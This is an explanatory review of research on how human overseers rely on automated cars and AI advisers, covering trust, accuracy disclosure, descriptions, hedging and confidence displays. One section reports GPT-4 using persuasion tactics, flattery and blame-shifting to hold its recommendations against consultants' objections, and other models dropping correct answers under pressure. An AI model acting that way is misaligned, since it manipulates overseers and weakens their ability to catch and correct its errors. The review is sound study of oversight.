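In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the videos to time each driver's reactions. Drivers who reported high trust in the car showed surprise at about the same moment as those who reported low trust, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, which they could glimpse from the top of a rise before the car in front hid it again. The typical low-trust driver then started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before,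 a difference of about 16 metres at that speed. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers' expectations change how much danger they will tolerate before acting. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows in the driver's eye. Drivers who expect to do the braking react when the image starts growing quickly, while those who expect the car to brake let it grow further, because it would look the same up to that point if the car were going to brake late but successfully.

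Trust alone doesn't explain who crashed. All 21 drivers who hit the object reported high trust, but so did 25 who avoided it. Those who crashed seemed to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had also paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Plausibly, the expectation made drivers wait, and their earlier inattention left some with too little time to recover.

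The study has important weaknesses. The researchers asked about trust after the event, when a driver who had just hit a balloon car might explain it by saying they had trusted the automation, so Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association. The participants worked for the company that made the car and knew they were on a test track. Some said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. No group drove manually, so the study can't show how many people would have hit the object in an ordinary car. The 28% is a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road, but the experiment shows that watching the road and knowing the rules are not always enough to prevent a crash.

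### Looking at an error without noticing it

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, cites the Volvo result as a reason to doubt that a human decision-maker will make military or workplace AI safe. The delay that caused the crashes matters less in code review than in driving, because a programmer usually has more than three seconds and can reread the code. But a programmer can also look straight at an error without recognising it.

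Radiologists also miss things in plain view when they are searching for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, including many who looked directly at it.

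Shin found a similar pattern in AI models. Shin gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest. The models reported the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

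Such an omission is a silent error, since the report on the nodule may be excellent. Shin argues that the model's omissions and the overseer's complacency can compound. Suppose a model omits half of the dangerous findings, and a doctor who reads the scans carefully catches 80% of those omissions. Together they miss 10% of the findings. If the doctor starts relying on the model and catches only 40%, they miss 30%, though the model has not changed. This is a prediction, as Shin did not test doctors working with these models.

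### Newer evidence from partly automated cars

Later driving research supports some steps in the sequence better than others. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a 2025 paper on warning sounds in cars, summarises evidence that drivers' eyes wander more when a car steers itself and their hands are off the wheel. They look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places where danger might appear. In four-week trials on real roads, using cars with 2017 technology, drivers using partial automation became more likely over time to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel.

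The evidence that drivers become worse at noticing hazards is more mixed. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier simulator studies found no major difference between manual driving and partial automation. In one, people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Their overall performance was similar in both conditions but declined more steeply under automation. The steeper decline fits the 1993 experiments, where the effect took about 20 minutes to appear.

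Lee and colleagues measured how drivers responded to hazards without asking them to press a button. In a simulated town, 48 drivers encountered pedestrians and oncoming cars, sometimes while driving manually and sometimes while supervising a car that steered itself. When driving manually, most reacted before a potential hazard became real, for example while a pedestrian was still walking towards the road. When supervising, they more often waited until the danger was real.

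A mistaken belief about the car probably doesn't explain the delay, because the researchers had told the drivers that it could not detect or respond to any hazard. The delay may reflect the rules of the experiment as well as weaker attention. A manual driver could simply ease off the accelerator as a precaution, but a supervising driver had to switch off the automation to do the same, after instructions to keep it on as much as possible.

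Carmakers and regulators have relied on driver monitoring to keep people attentive. Newer European-style type-approval rules allow hands-free driving as long as the driver watches the road, and require the car to track the driver's gaze. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, built a monitor of this kind into a simulator. It warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds in any thirty. Forty-five people each made five city drives over about two weeks.

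The monitor seems to have kept the total time drivers spent looking away steady, at around 20%. Individual glances away from the road still appeared to grow somewhat longer over the drives, though the researchers did not test this trend statistically. Drivers' trust before each drive also rose. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and a construction barrier behind it, and gave no warning. An attentive driver had almost six seconds to react.

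For 22 participants, the car had driven perfectly until then. Eight of them came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the barrier, including two who hit it. The other 23 had driven a car that regularly reached its limits, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain, and prompted them to take over. Four of them came that close, including one who crashed. This second group reacted significantly faster, which resembles the advantage of variable reliability in the 1993 flight simulation. However, the researchers ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart instead of assigning people at random. The second group's practice at taking over may also have helped as much as the lower trust they reported.

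It is less clear whether keeping drivers' hands on the wheel helps. Doing so made no detectable difference to steering times on the Volvo track, where drivers had to realise that the car would not avoid the object. But Lee and colleagues cite a recent study in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way when the car starts to drift, but can't feel a garbage bag in the road ahead.

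## What changes when people are told how good a system is

Neither the Volvo experiment nor Dell'Acqua's can isolate the effect of belief. Drivers who trusted the car may also have differed from the others in temperament or driving habits, and recruiters who read that their AI was better were in fact given a better one.

A cleaner method is to show everyone the same output and vary only what they are told about its source, assigning people to groups at random. The groups are then alike on average at the start, so if one corrects the output less often, the difference can be attributed to what its members were told.

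A label saying who or what produced something can change several beliefs at once. A developer who learns that a command came from a colleague rather than a coding agent may revise their beliefs about how likely it is to be wrong, who will be blamed, and how awkward it would be to reject it. A statement that a system is right 60% of the time is narrower, so experiments with accuracy figures are easier to interpret than experiments with labels.

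### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work in a familiar subject, a list marking each of its five answers as right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was always wrong. It was either too harsh, for a student who had four right answers and deserved an 8, or too lenient, for a student who had one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomized which case each teacher saw and whether the grade was attributed to a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then entered their own grade.

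Anyone could work out the fair grade by counting the right answers, so the experiment tests people's willingness to override an error more than their skill at finding one.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be 3 points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points off if it came from a colleague and 1.58 points off if it came from an AI, so they removed about 54% of the colleague's error and 47% of the AI's. Adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics raises the difference to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The headline result, that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, is based on this adjusted difference. The raw averages differ by about 14%.

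When the suggested grade was too lenient, teachers' final grades were off by 1.93 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 if it was labelled as an AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate is imprecise enough that its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the label mattered significantly more for harsh grades than for lenient ones. Teachers also left more of the error in place when the suggestion was lenient, whichever label they saw.

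The label affected harsh grades most among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49), teachers under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). Among science and maths teachers, older teachers and those with less education or technological confidence, the effect was small and not statistically significant. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the younger, better educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, including age. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ.

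On average, the teachers rated the AI's ability, fairness and sense of responsibility below a colleague's, and they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Someone who had only surveyed the teachers' attitudes would probably have predicted that they would correct the AI more.

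Megalokonomou argues that teachers corrected the AI less because people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The ratings fit another explanation at least as well. Teachers thought better of a lenient colleague than of a harsh one, but their opinion of the AI hardly depended on whether it had been too lenient or too harsh. So harshness may have lowered the colleague's credibility without raising the AI's. If so, teachers would have corrected the colleague more because a harsh colleague seemed unfair, and they would not have reacted that way to the AI.

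Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader after choosing their own grade, so those who had just left a grade unchanged had a reason to rate the grader highly. The estimate also assumes that the AI label raised perceived ability when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that teachers rated the AI's ability lower in both cases.

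An AI label doesn't always change how people respond. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on policy messages with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, and found the messages equally persuasive with and without them. The word "AI" gives no information about how good a system is, so people have to judge that from their own expectations, which may be wrong.

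### Telling people the accuracy

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured those expectations and then corrected them for some participants. The 545 American participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one tells the truth. Each participant guessed the truthful contestant in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it or keep their own. Participants earned $3 if their final guess was right on one transcript picked at random.

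The AI's guesses came from a system based on GPT-4 that was right on 56% of the researchers' transcripts. The researchers chose which five transcripts to show so that the AI adviser was right on one, two or three of them (20%, 40% or 60%). They told only about half of the participants how many the AI had got right.

Participants who weren't given an accuracy figure expected the AI to be right about three times in five, whichever adviser they had. The more accurate a person expected the AI to be, the more likely they were to switch to its guess.

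| The AI's true accuracy | Expected accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy after advice, hidden | Change in accuracy after advice, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 60% | 22% | 14% | −5 points † | +0.4 points |
| 40% | about 60% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | about 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points † | +10 points † |

The expectations come from people who did not know the accuracy. Switches are a share of all transcripts. The last two columns compare each group's final guesses with its own first guesses, and a dagger marks a statistically significant change.

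When the accuracy was hidden, people switched about as often to the worst adviser as to the best, and the worst one made them less accurate than they had been alone. Disclosing the accuracy cut switching by roughly a third for the two weaker advisers, which people had overestimated, but made almost no difference for the 60% adviser, which they had judged about right. This is good evidence that people relied too much on the weaker advisers because they expected them to be more accurate than they were. People responded to a plain figure here, although Collins suspected that Dell'Acqua's recruiters had not.

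The benefit for the final guesses is less clear. People who knew they had the 20% adviser finished with 25% of their answers right, compared with 26% for people who didn't know. The uninformed group's score fell from its first guesses and the informed group's didn't, but the informed group happened to start lower, at about 25% against 31%. The evidence of a benefit is stronger for the 40% adviser, where the informed group finished at 44% and the uninformed group at 38%.

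Some people also still relied too much on the adviser after being told how accurate it was. Picking a contestant at random would be right a third of the time, so nobody should switch to the choice of an adviser that is right a fifth of the time. People who knew the adviser's accuracy still switched on 14% of transcripts.

Participants made the opposite mistake with the best adviser and relied on it too little. Anyone who accepted all of its guesses would have got 60% right, but participants got only 46% to 48% right, even when they knew how accurate it was. They seem to have overrated themselves, putting their own chance of being right at about 60% when it was about 37%, so the AI's guesses seemed no better than theirs. Telling people how good a system is will not lead them to rely on it the right amount if they misjudge their own ability.

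The accuracy figure in this experiment was also unusually informative. Participants learned how many of these particular five guesses were right, from researchers with no reason to mislead them. In practice, an overseer usually has an average from someone else's test on different tasks, and sometimes has only the confidence stated in the system's own output.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked people to estimate the AI's accuracy before seeing its guesses. People still estimated about 60%, but being asked changed how often they switched to the 20% adviser. So measuring a belief can change the behaviour that the belief is meant to explain.

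### Beliefs that carry over from one task to another

A general-purpose assistant has no single accuracy figure to disclose. It might be excellent at answering questions about a photograph but poor at spotting grammar mistakes, and people who have watched it do one task may form expectations about how well it does the other.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this carry-over in 240 people. Each person worked with one simulated assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to get 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel problems and 90% of the picture questions right. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated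 the assistant's chance of getting the next item right.

People carried part of their estimate of the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. If one person finished a task believing that the assistant was right 90% of the time and another finished believing 30%, the first would begin the next task with an estimate about 18 points higher.

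Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict, because a system's skill at one task is some evidence of its skill at another. A person who is optimistic about AI in general would give high estimates at the end of one task and the start of the next even without any carry-over, but optimism can't be the whole explanation. When the analysis left out people's stated beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted their starting estimates on the next, and because the order was random, that accuracy was unrelated to anyone's temperament.

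Participants were slow to correct these beliefs with experience. They revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence) required. Suppose a person starts the grammar task expecting 70% accuracy, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. If three of the next ten answers are right, the total is 10 out of 20, so their estimate should fall to 50%. Moving half as far would leave them at about 60%, twice the true accuracy of 30%.

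When a participant's estimate was 10 points higher, the odds that they handed over the next item were nearly 20% higher. Among people with the same estimate, those who were more confident in themselves handed over less. Handing over an item meant accepting the answer before seeing it, so participants who did this gave up the chance to check or override it.

Lee and See described this as a problem of specificity. Someone who has a good experience with an assistant on easy work is likely to overestimate it when they begin harder work, and might need many more than ten errors to correct that estimate. Biswas and colleagues' participants learned slowly even though they saw the right answer every time, and they would have learned even less from silent errors.

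### Machine, tool or companion

Most people never see an accuracy figure for the systems they use. They hear descriptions in advertisements, news reports and conversation, which are more about what AI is than how often it is right.

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested three ways of describing language models, each in a video of less than five minutes. The first video presented them as machines and explained how they predict the next word, the second as tools with uses such as summarising text, and the third as companions that could connect with people. In the first experiment, 470 adults without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none, then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or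 feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, but people who watched it trusted the models' output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). A description can therefore strengthen people's belief that a system has something like a mind without strengthening their belief that it does its job well.

A second experiment, with 604 people, measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Its answers, which the researchers had prepared, were right half of the time, and half of them contradicted themselves. For example, a participant might read that it is possible to dive at a sunken city, and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

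The videos made no significant difference to overall reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups were within about two percentage points of each other. The exception was Theta's self-contradictory answers. People who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of these, compared with an average of 62% across all groups. Knowing that a model works by predicting words may help people take a contradiction seriously.

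This extra caution was unlikely to help them, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error. The result is still more useful than a general fall in trust would have been, because the machine video reduced agreement only where something was visibly wrong.

Descriptions of a system's motives can have larger effects. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, gave people the same mental health chatbot but told some that it was caring, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. According to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI*, most people in the first group found it caring, and they rated it as more trustworthy and effective than the others did. But only 24%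 of those told that it was trying to manipulate them into buying its service saw it as malicious.

That description was the closest any of these experiments came to making people believe an AI was dangerous, and about three-quarters of the people who heard it did not report seeing any malice. Pat Pataranutaporn suggested that people are inclined to be positive and want to judge for themselves. The chatbot's behaviour might also have outweighed the description, since nothing in the account suggests that it tried to manipulate anyone.

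Conversations also became more positive when people believed the chatbot was caring and more negative when they believed it was manipulative. Pataranutaporn told MIT News that when users change their behaviour, the AI's replies change too. This weakens the design, because people who start with the same chatbot no longer see the same output after a few messages. Some of the difference in their ratings may reflect real differences in what the chatbot wrote. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing Theta's answers in advance, but this made the conversation less realistic.

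Believing that an AI is involved can affect people even when there is no AI. Axios describes an experiment in which players of a word puzzle rated the game more highly when they thought an AI was adjusting its difficulty, although nothing was. Thomas Kosch, who studies human-AI interaction, has found that people also take more risks when they think an AI is supporting them. That finding is more worrying for oversight, because a safety feature that does very little might still make people less vigilant.

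### Whether knowing more about AI protects people

The teacher experiment gives some reason to doubt that people who know more about AI are less prone to overreliance, as they should be if false expectations cause it. So does the study by Biswas and colleagues, in which participants who scored higher on AI literacy began with higher expectations of the assistant.

An older survey suggests the relationship might be curved. Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an algorithm. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would overestimate their own understanding and the system, and people who knew a lot would recognise its limits. The results broadly matched, and people with the least knowledge and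 experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most.

Relying on automation too much and relying on it too little have both led to deaths in military operations. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The organisation operating the system normally left the automated settings on. In 1988, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

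The curve could explain the teachers' results. A teacher who is confident with technology has not necessarily learned how AI graders fail, and may know just enough to be overconfident. But Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate their own technological literacy and did not test their knowledge of AI, so their place on the curve is unknown. Horowitz and Kahn's survey also dates from a time when far fewer people used AI, so a level of experience that counted as high then may be ordinary now.

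A more basic weakness is that Horowitz and Kahn couldn't assign people a level of knowledge about AI. People who know a lot about AI differ from other people in education, occupation and much else, so the curve is only a correlation. The researchers could vary the description of the adviser, and they found that people responded to how competent it sounded.

The same caution applies to a more encouraging result. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier survey who were similar in age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This may be because all cadets receive some training in AI and in high-stakes decisions. But the army had also selected them, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and they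 took it in May 2025, about two years after the preprint of the earlier study appeared. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that the training made the difference.

### From accepting advice to stopping a system

The effects of a description may not last. Each Greek teacher graded one piece of work, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, and Chen and colleagues did not test how long the effect of their videos persists. Using a system may weaken the effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had not yet used Theta rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.8 out of 7, while those who had first answered the eight questions with its help rated them at 5.4.

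Nearly all of these experiments also measure whether people accept a piece of advice, which is only part of oversight. The teachers had to override a grade, but they had a checklist with the checking already done. The game-show participants could keep or replace a guess, but they could check the AI's guess only by thinking about the transcript again. Nobody had to watch a system for hours or find an unflagged error in a long report.

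No one could shut the system down either, and how people override a system may not predict how they would shut it down. Replacing a 5 with an 8 takes a moment and sacrifices nothing else, while shutting a system down gives up all the work it would have done later. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks left, each worth $10 if done correctly. Someone who believes the agent is right 80% of the time expects to lose $800 by stopping it, and someone who believes it is right 95% of the time expects to lose $950. On that basis, a higher opinion of the agent should make people slower to stop it.

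But if both people also suspect that the agent is copying customer records, the one who thinks it more capable may expect it to copy more before anyone can intervene, and so have more reason to stop it at once. People can learn about the agent's competence from an accuracy figure, but not whether it is copying records. An experiment on shutdown would have to vary beliefs about competence and beliefs about misconduct separately, and give people a running system that they could stop.

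## How a system's own account of its competence affects checking

Few people who use a language model know how accurate it is, and they can infer little from the label "AI". They can still judge the model by what it writes. It may state its confidence, hedge, explain an answer at length, say that it can't do a task, or defend an answer when someone objects.

A model's explanations, admissions of limits and stated confidence all come from the same model that produced the answer, and any of them can be as wrong as the answer itself. A model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and it may attach the same admission of limits to every answer. Its stated confidence tends to be too high. *Mind the Confidence Gap*, a 2025 comparison of language models, found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident on open-ended questions.

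### What models know and what readers can tell

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and that probability tends to be higher when the answer is right. Users don't normally see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the judgments of 301 people, who read a model's answers and estimated the chance that each was right.

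People who read the models' ordinary explanations did not get most of the information in the models' probabilities. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The readers gave the right answer a higher estimate only 59% or 60% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

People also thought the models were more accurate than they were on multiple-choice questions. The size of this error may be different elsewhere, because the researchers chose to include many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, so someone used to better performance would naturally overestimate them. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5, are also old.

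In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they said the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". More confident wording and longer explanations both raised people's estimates, but the extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who asks a model for a fuller explanation may therefore feel better informed without being any better at finding its mistakes.

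Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that expresses its confidence more accurately by keeping only the judgments where the wording matched the hidden probability. People's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, though, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a non-expert what the right one is. Someone who could look up the right answer might benefit more.

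### Detail and tone

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied both the detail and the confidence of AI responses in a preregistered experiment with 304 people. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response to each one. Some responses contained one fact and one citation, while others contained several of each, plus statistics. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

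Detailed responses moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones. Compared with a hesitant tone, a neutral tone moved people 5.8 points further and an emphatic tone 3.4 points further. Detail also multiplied the odds that someone switched sides by about 2.4, and a neutral tone by about 2.1. An emphatic tone had no significant effect on switching, so sounding more certain does not always make a model more persuasive.

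The AI was always right on factual claims, so being persuaded helped participants, whose accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment shows that detail and tone change beliefs even when the AI's accuracy stays the same, but not that they lead people to accept errors. Participants also had no way to check anything, so any effect on oversight can only be inferred from the change in belief.

### Hedging

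A hedge can change what people do as well as what they believe. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study of how models express uncertainty, measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% after "I believe it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Each figure seems to be based on only about 25 responses, but the differences are very large.

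Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group and impersonal for the other.

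| | No AI | AI without hedges | "I'm not sure, but…" | "There is uncertainty, but…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% † | 81% | 75% † | 78% |
| Right overall | 74% † | 64% | 73% † | 68% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 48% | 40% |

A dagger marks a significant difference from the group whose AI never hedged. The last two rows come from an exploratory analysis.

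The first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more careful. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also seem to have become warier in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, they were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

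People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future (2.9 on a five-point scale, against 3.3). The hedges also did not eliminate overreliance. People with no AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong, and 93% of them reported doing their own searches.

A more detailed display of uncertainty can have the opposite effect on checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with prepared AI answers, half of them wrong, and logged whether they clicked on links or searched the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on individual words marked as uncertain.

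People who saw a score for each step clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The estimates of clicking vary a lot between the paper's analyses, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. People who saw the scores did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but did not significantly change how much people checked.

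None of the displays made people more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step scores let people assess reliability without leaving the page. But the model also produced the scores, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. An overseer who studies the scores instead of consulting an outside source has no independent check on the answer.

### When the overseer objects

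An overseer who suspects a mistake may ask the model about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants from Boston Consulting Group did this. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

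When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and information to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments, reassurance and claims to credibility. In some apologies, it played down its errors or shifted the blame, for example by saying that the consultant had not provided financial data.

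Suppose an overseer is 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong, and is right to object. If the model defends right and wrong answers equally often, its defence is no evidence either way, and the overseer should stay at 70%. But if the overseer assumes that the model defends 90% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones, a defence would lower their estimate to 44%, and they would probably withdraw the objection. They would have reasoned correctly from a false belief about how the model responds to criticism. Any new statistics in the defence would also give them more claims to check, which could discourage them from objecting next time.

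The study does not show how often this happens. The researchers classified what GPT-4 wrote but did not compare it with a model that conceded its mistakes, so the effect on the consultants' decisions is uncertain. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include everyone in the experiment and not just those who challenged the model. Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023, that the business case may have had no correct answer, and that a model asked to validate its answer will defend it, as people do. The last point suggests that part of the problem is asking "Why do you recommend this brand?", which invites a justification, instead of "What would make this recommendation wrong?", which at least invites objections.

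Other models have the opposite fault and abandon their answers too easily when challenged. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, a 2025 study of how models respond to rebuttals, DeepSeek-V3 abandoned 27% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones when asked "Are you sure?" If half of its answers are right to begin with, about 65% of those it keeps are right, so asking gives the overseer a little information. When contradicted casually but confidently, the model abandoned 70% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, another 2025 study, put nine models through three rounds of misleading arguments, and even the best, GPT-4o, kept the right answer in only 27% of cases.

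Some models may therefore resist an overseer who is right, and others may agree with one who is wrong, because their replies depend too much on how they handle disagreement. Newer models may do better, but an overseer can't tell that from the conversation. Checking the disputed claim against a source outside the chat is safer.

### Useful hedges and empty ones

A model that admits its limits may keep people alert, as the random hedges did. But if it hedges on everything, people cannot use its hedges to decide what to check, and they may start to ignore the hedges or reject good answers.

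Random hedges helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues partly because the AI was wrong half of the time, and they could do harm with a more accurate system. When the AI hedged with the impersonal wording, people were right 15 percentage points more often on its wrong answers but 12 points less often on its right ones. If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, hedging would have led to about nine more mistakes per 100 hedged answers, though this is a rough estimate from an exploratory comparison.

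A hedge is much more useful when it shows the overseer which answers to check. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong and hedges on 100 answers, including 12 of the wrong ones. The error rate is then 12% among the hedged answers and 0.9% among the rest. With the earlier threshold of 1.25%, the overseer should check only the hedged answers, which costs about $11 an answer instead of the $14 for checking everything. If the system hedges on all 1,000 answers, the error rate among hedged answers is the same 2% as overall, so the hedges don't help the overseer choose which answers to check.

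Current models can only partly tell which of their answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes this ability from knowing how often they are wrong. A model that gives 75% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated if it is right three times in four, but its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In realistic tests, when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, models have higher confidence in the right one in roughly 70% to 85% of pairs. At that level, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of the right ones. If the model hedged on the doubtful answers instead, users would still see them, but a great many right answers would be hedged.

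Microsoft's guidance for product designers recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises testing them with a system's actual users. The advice to test is sound, given how differently people responded to a hedge and to step-by-step scores.

If a system is always modest about its abilities, people might also guard against it less, for example by giving it access to files they would withhold from a more impressive system. None of these experiments measured that.

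### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published guidelines for model behavior cover both confidence and disagreement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" and "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules in an early 2025 version. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted the model under that version to be "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise".

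The rule on sycophancy ranked above the one on uncertainty, which was only a guideline. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to never letting customisation or personalisation override anything above the guideline level. It encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same, but does not require it. If expressing uncertainty is still a guideline, a product could have a confident personality that rarely hedges and still comply with this commitment.

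In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be honest and "broadly safe", which it defines as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI during the current phase of development". *Claude's Constitution*, an independent summary, describes this honesty as calibrated, non-manipulative and free of "epistemic cowardice" (roughly, being vague to avoid taking a position). That would rule out both unwarranted confidence and hedging on everything. Anthropic's constitution also treats excessive caution as a real risk.

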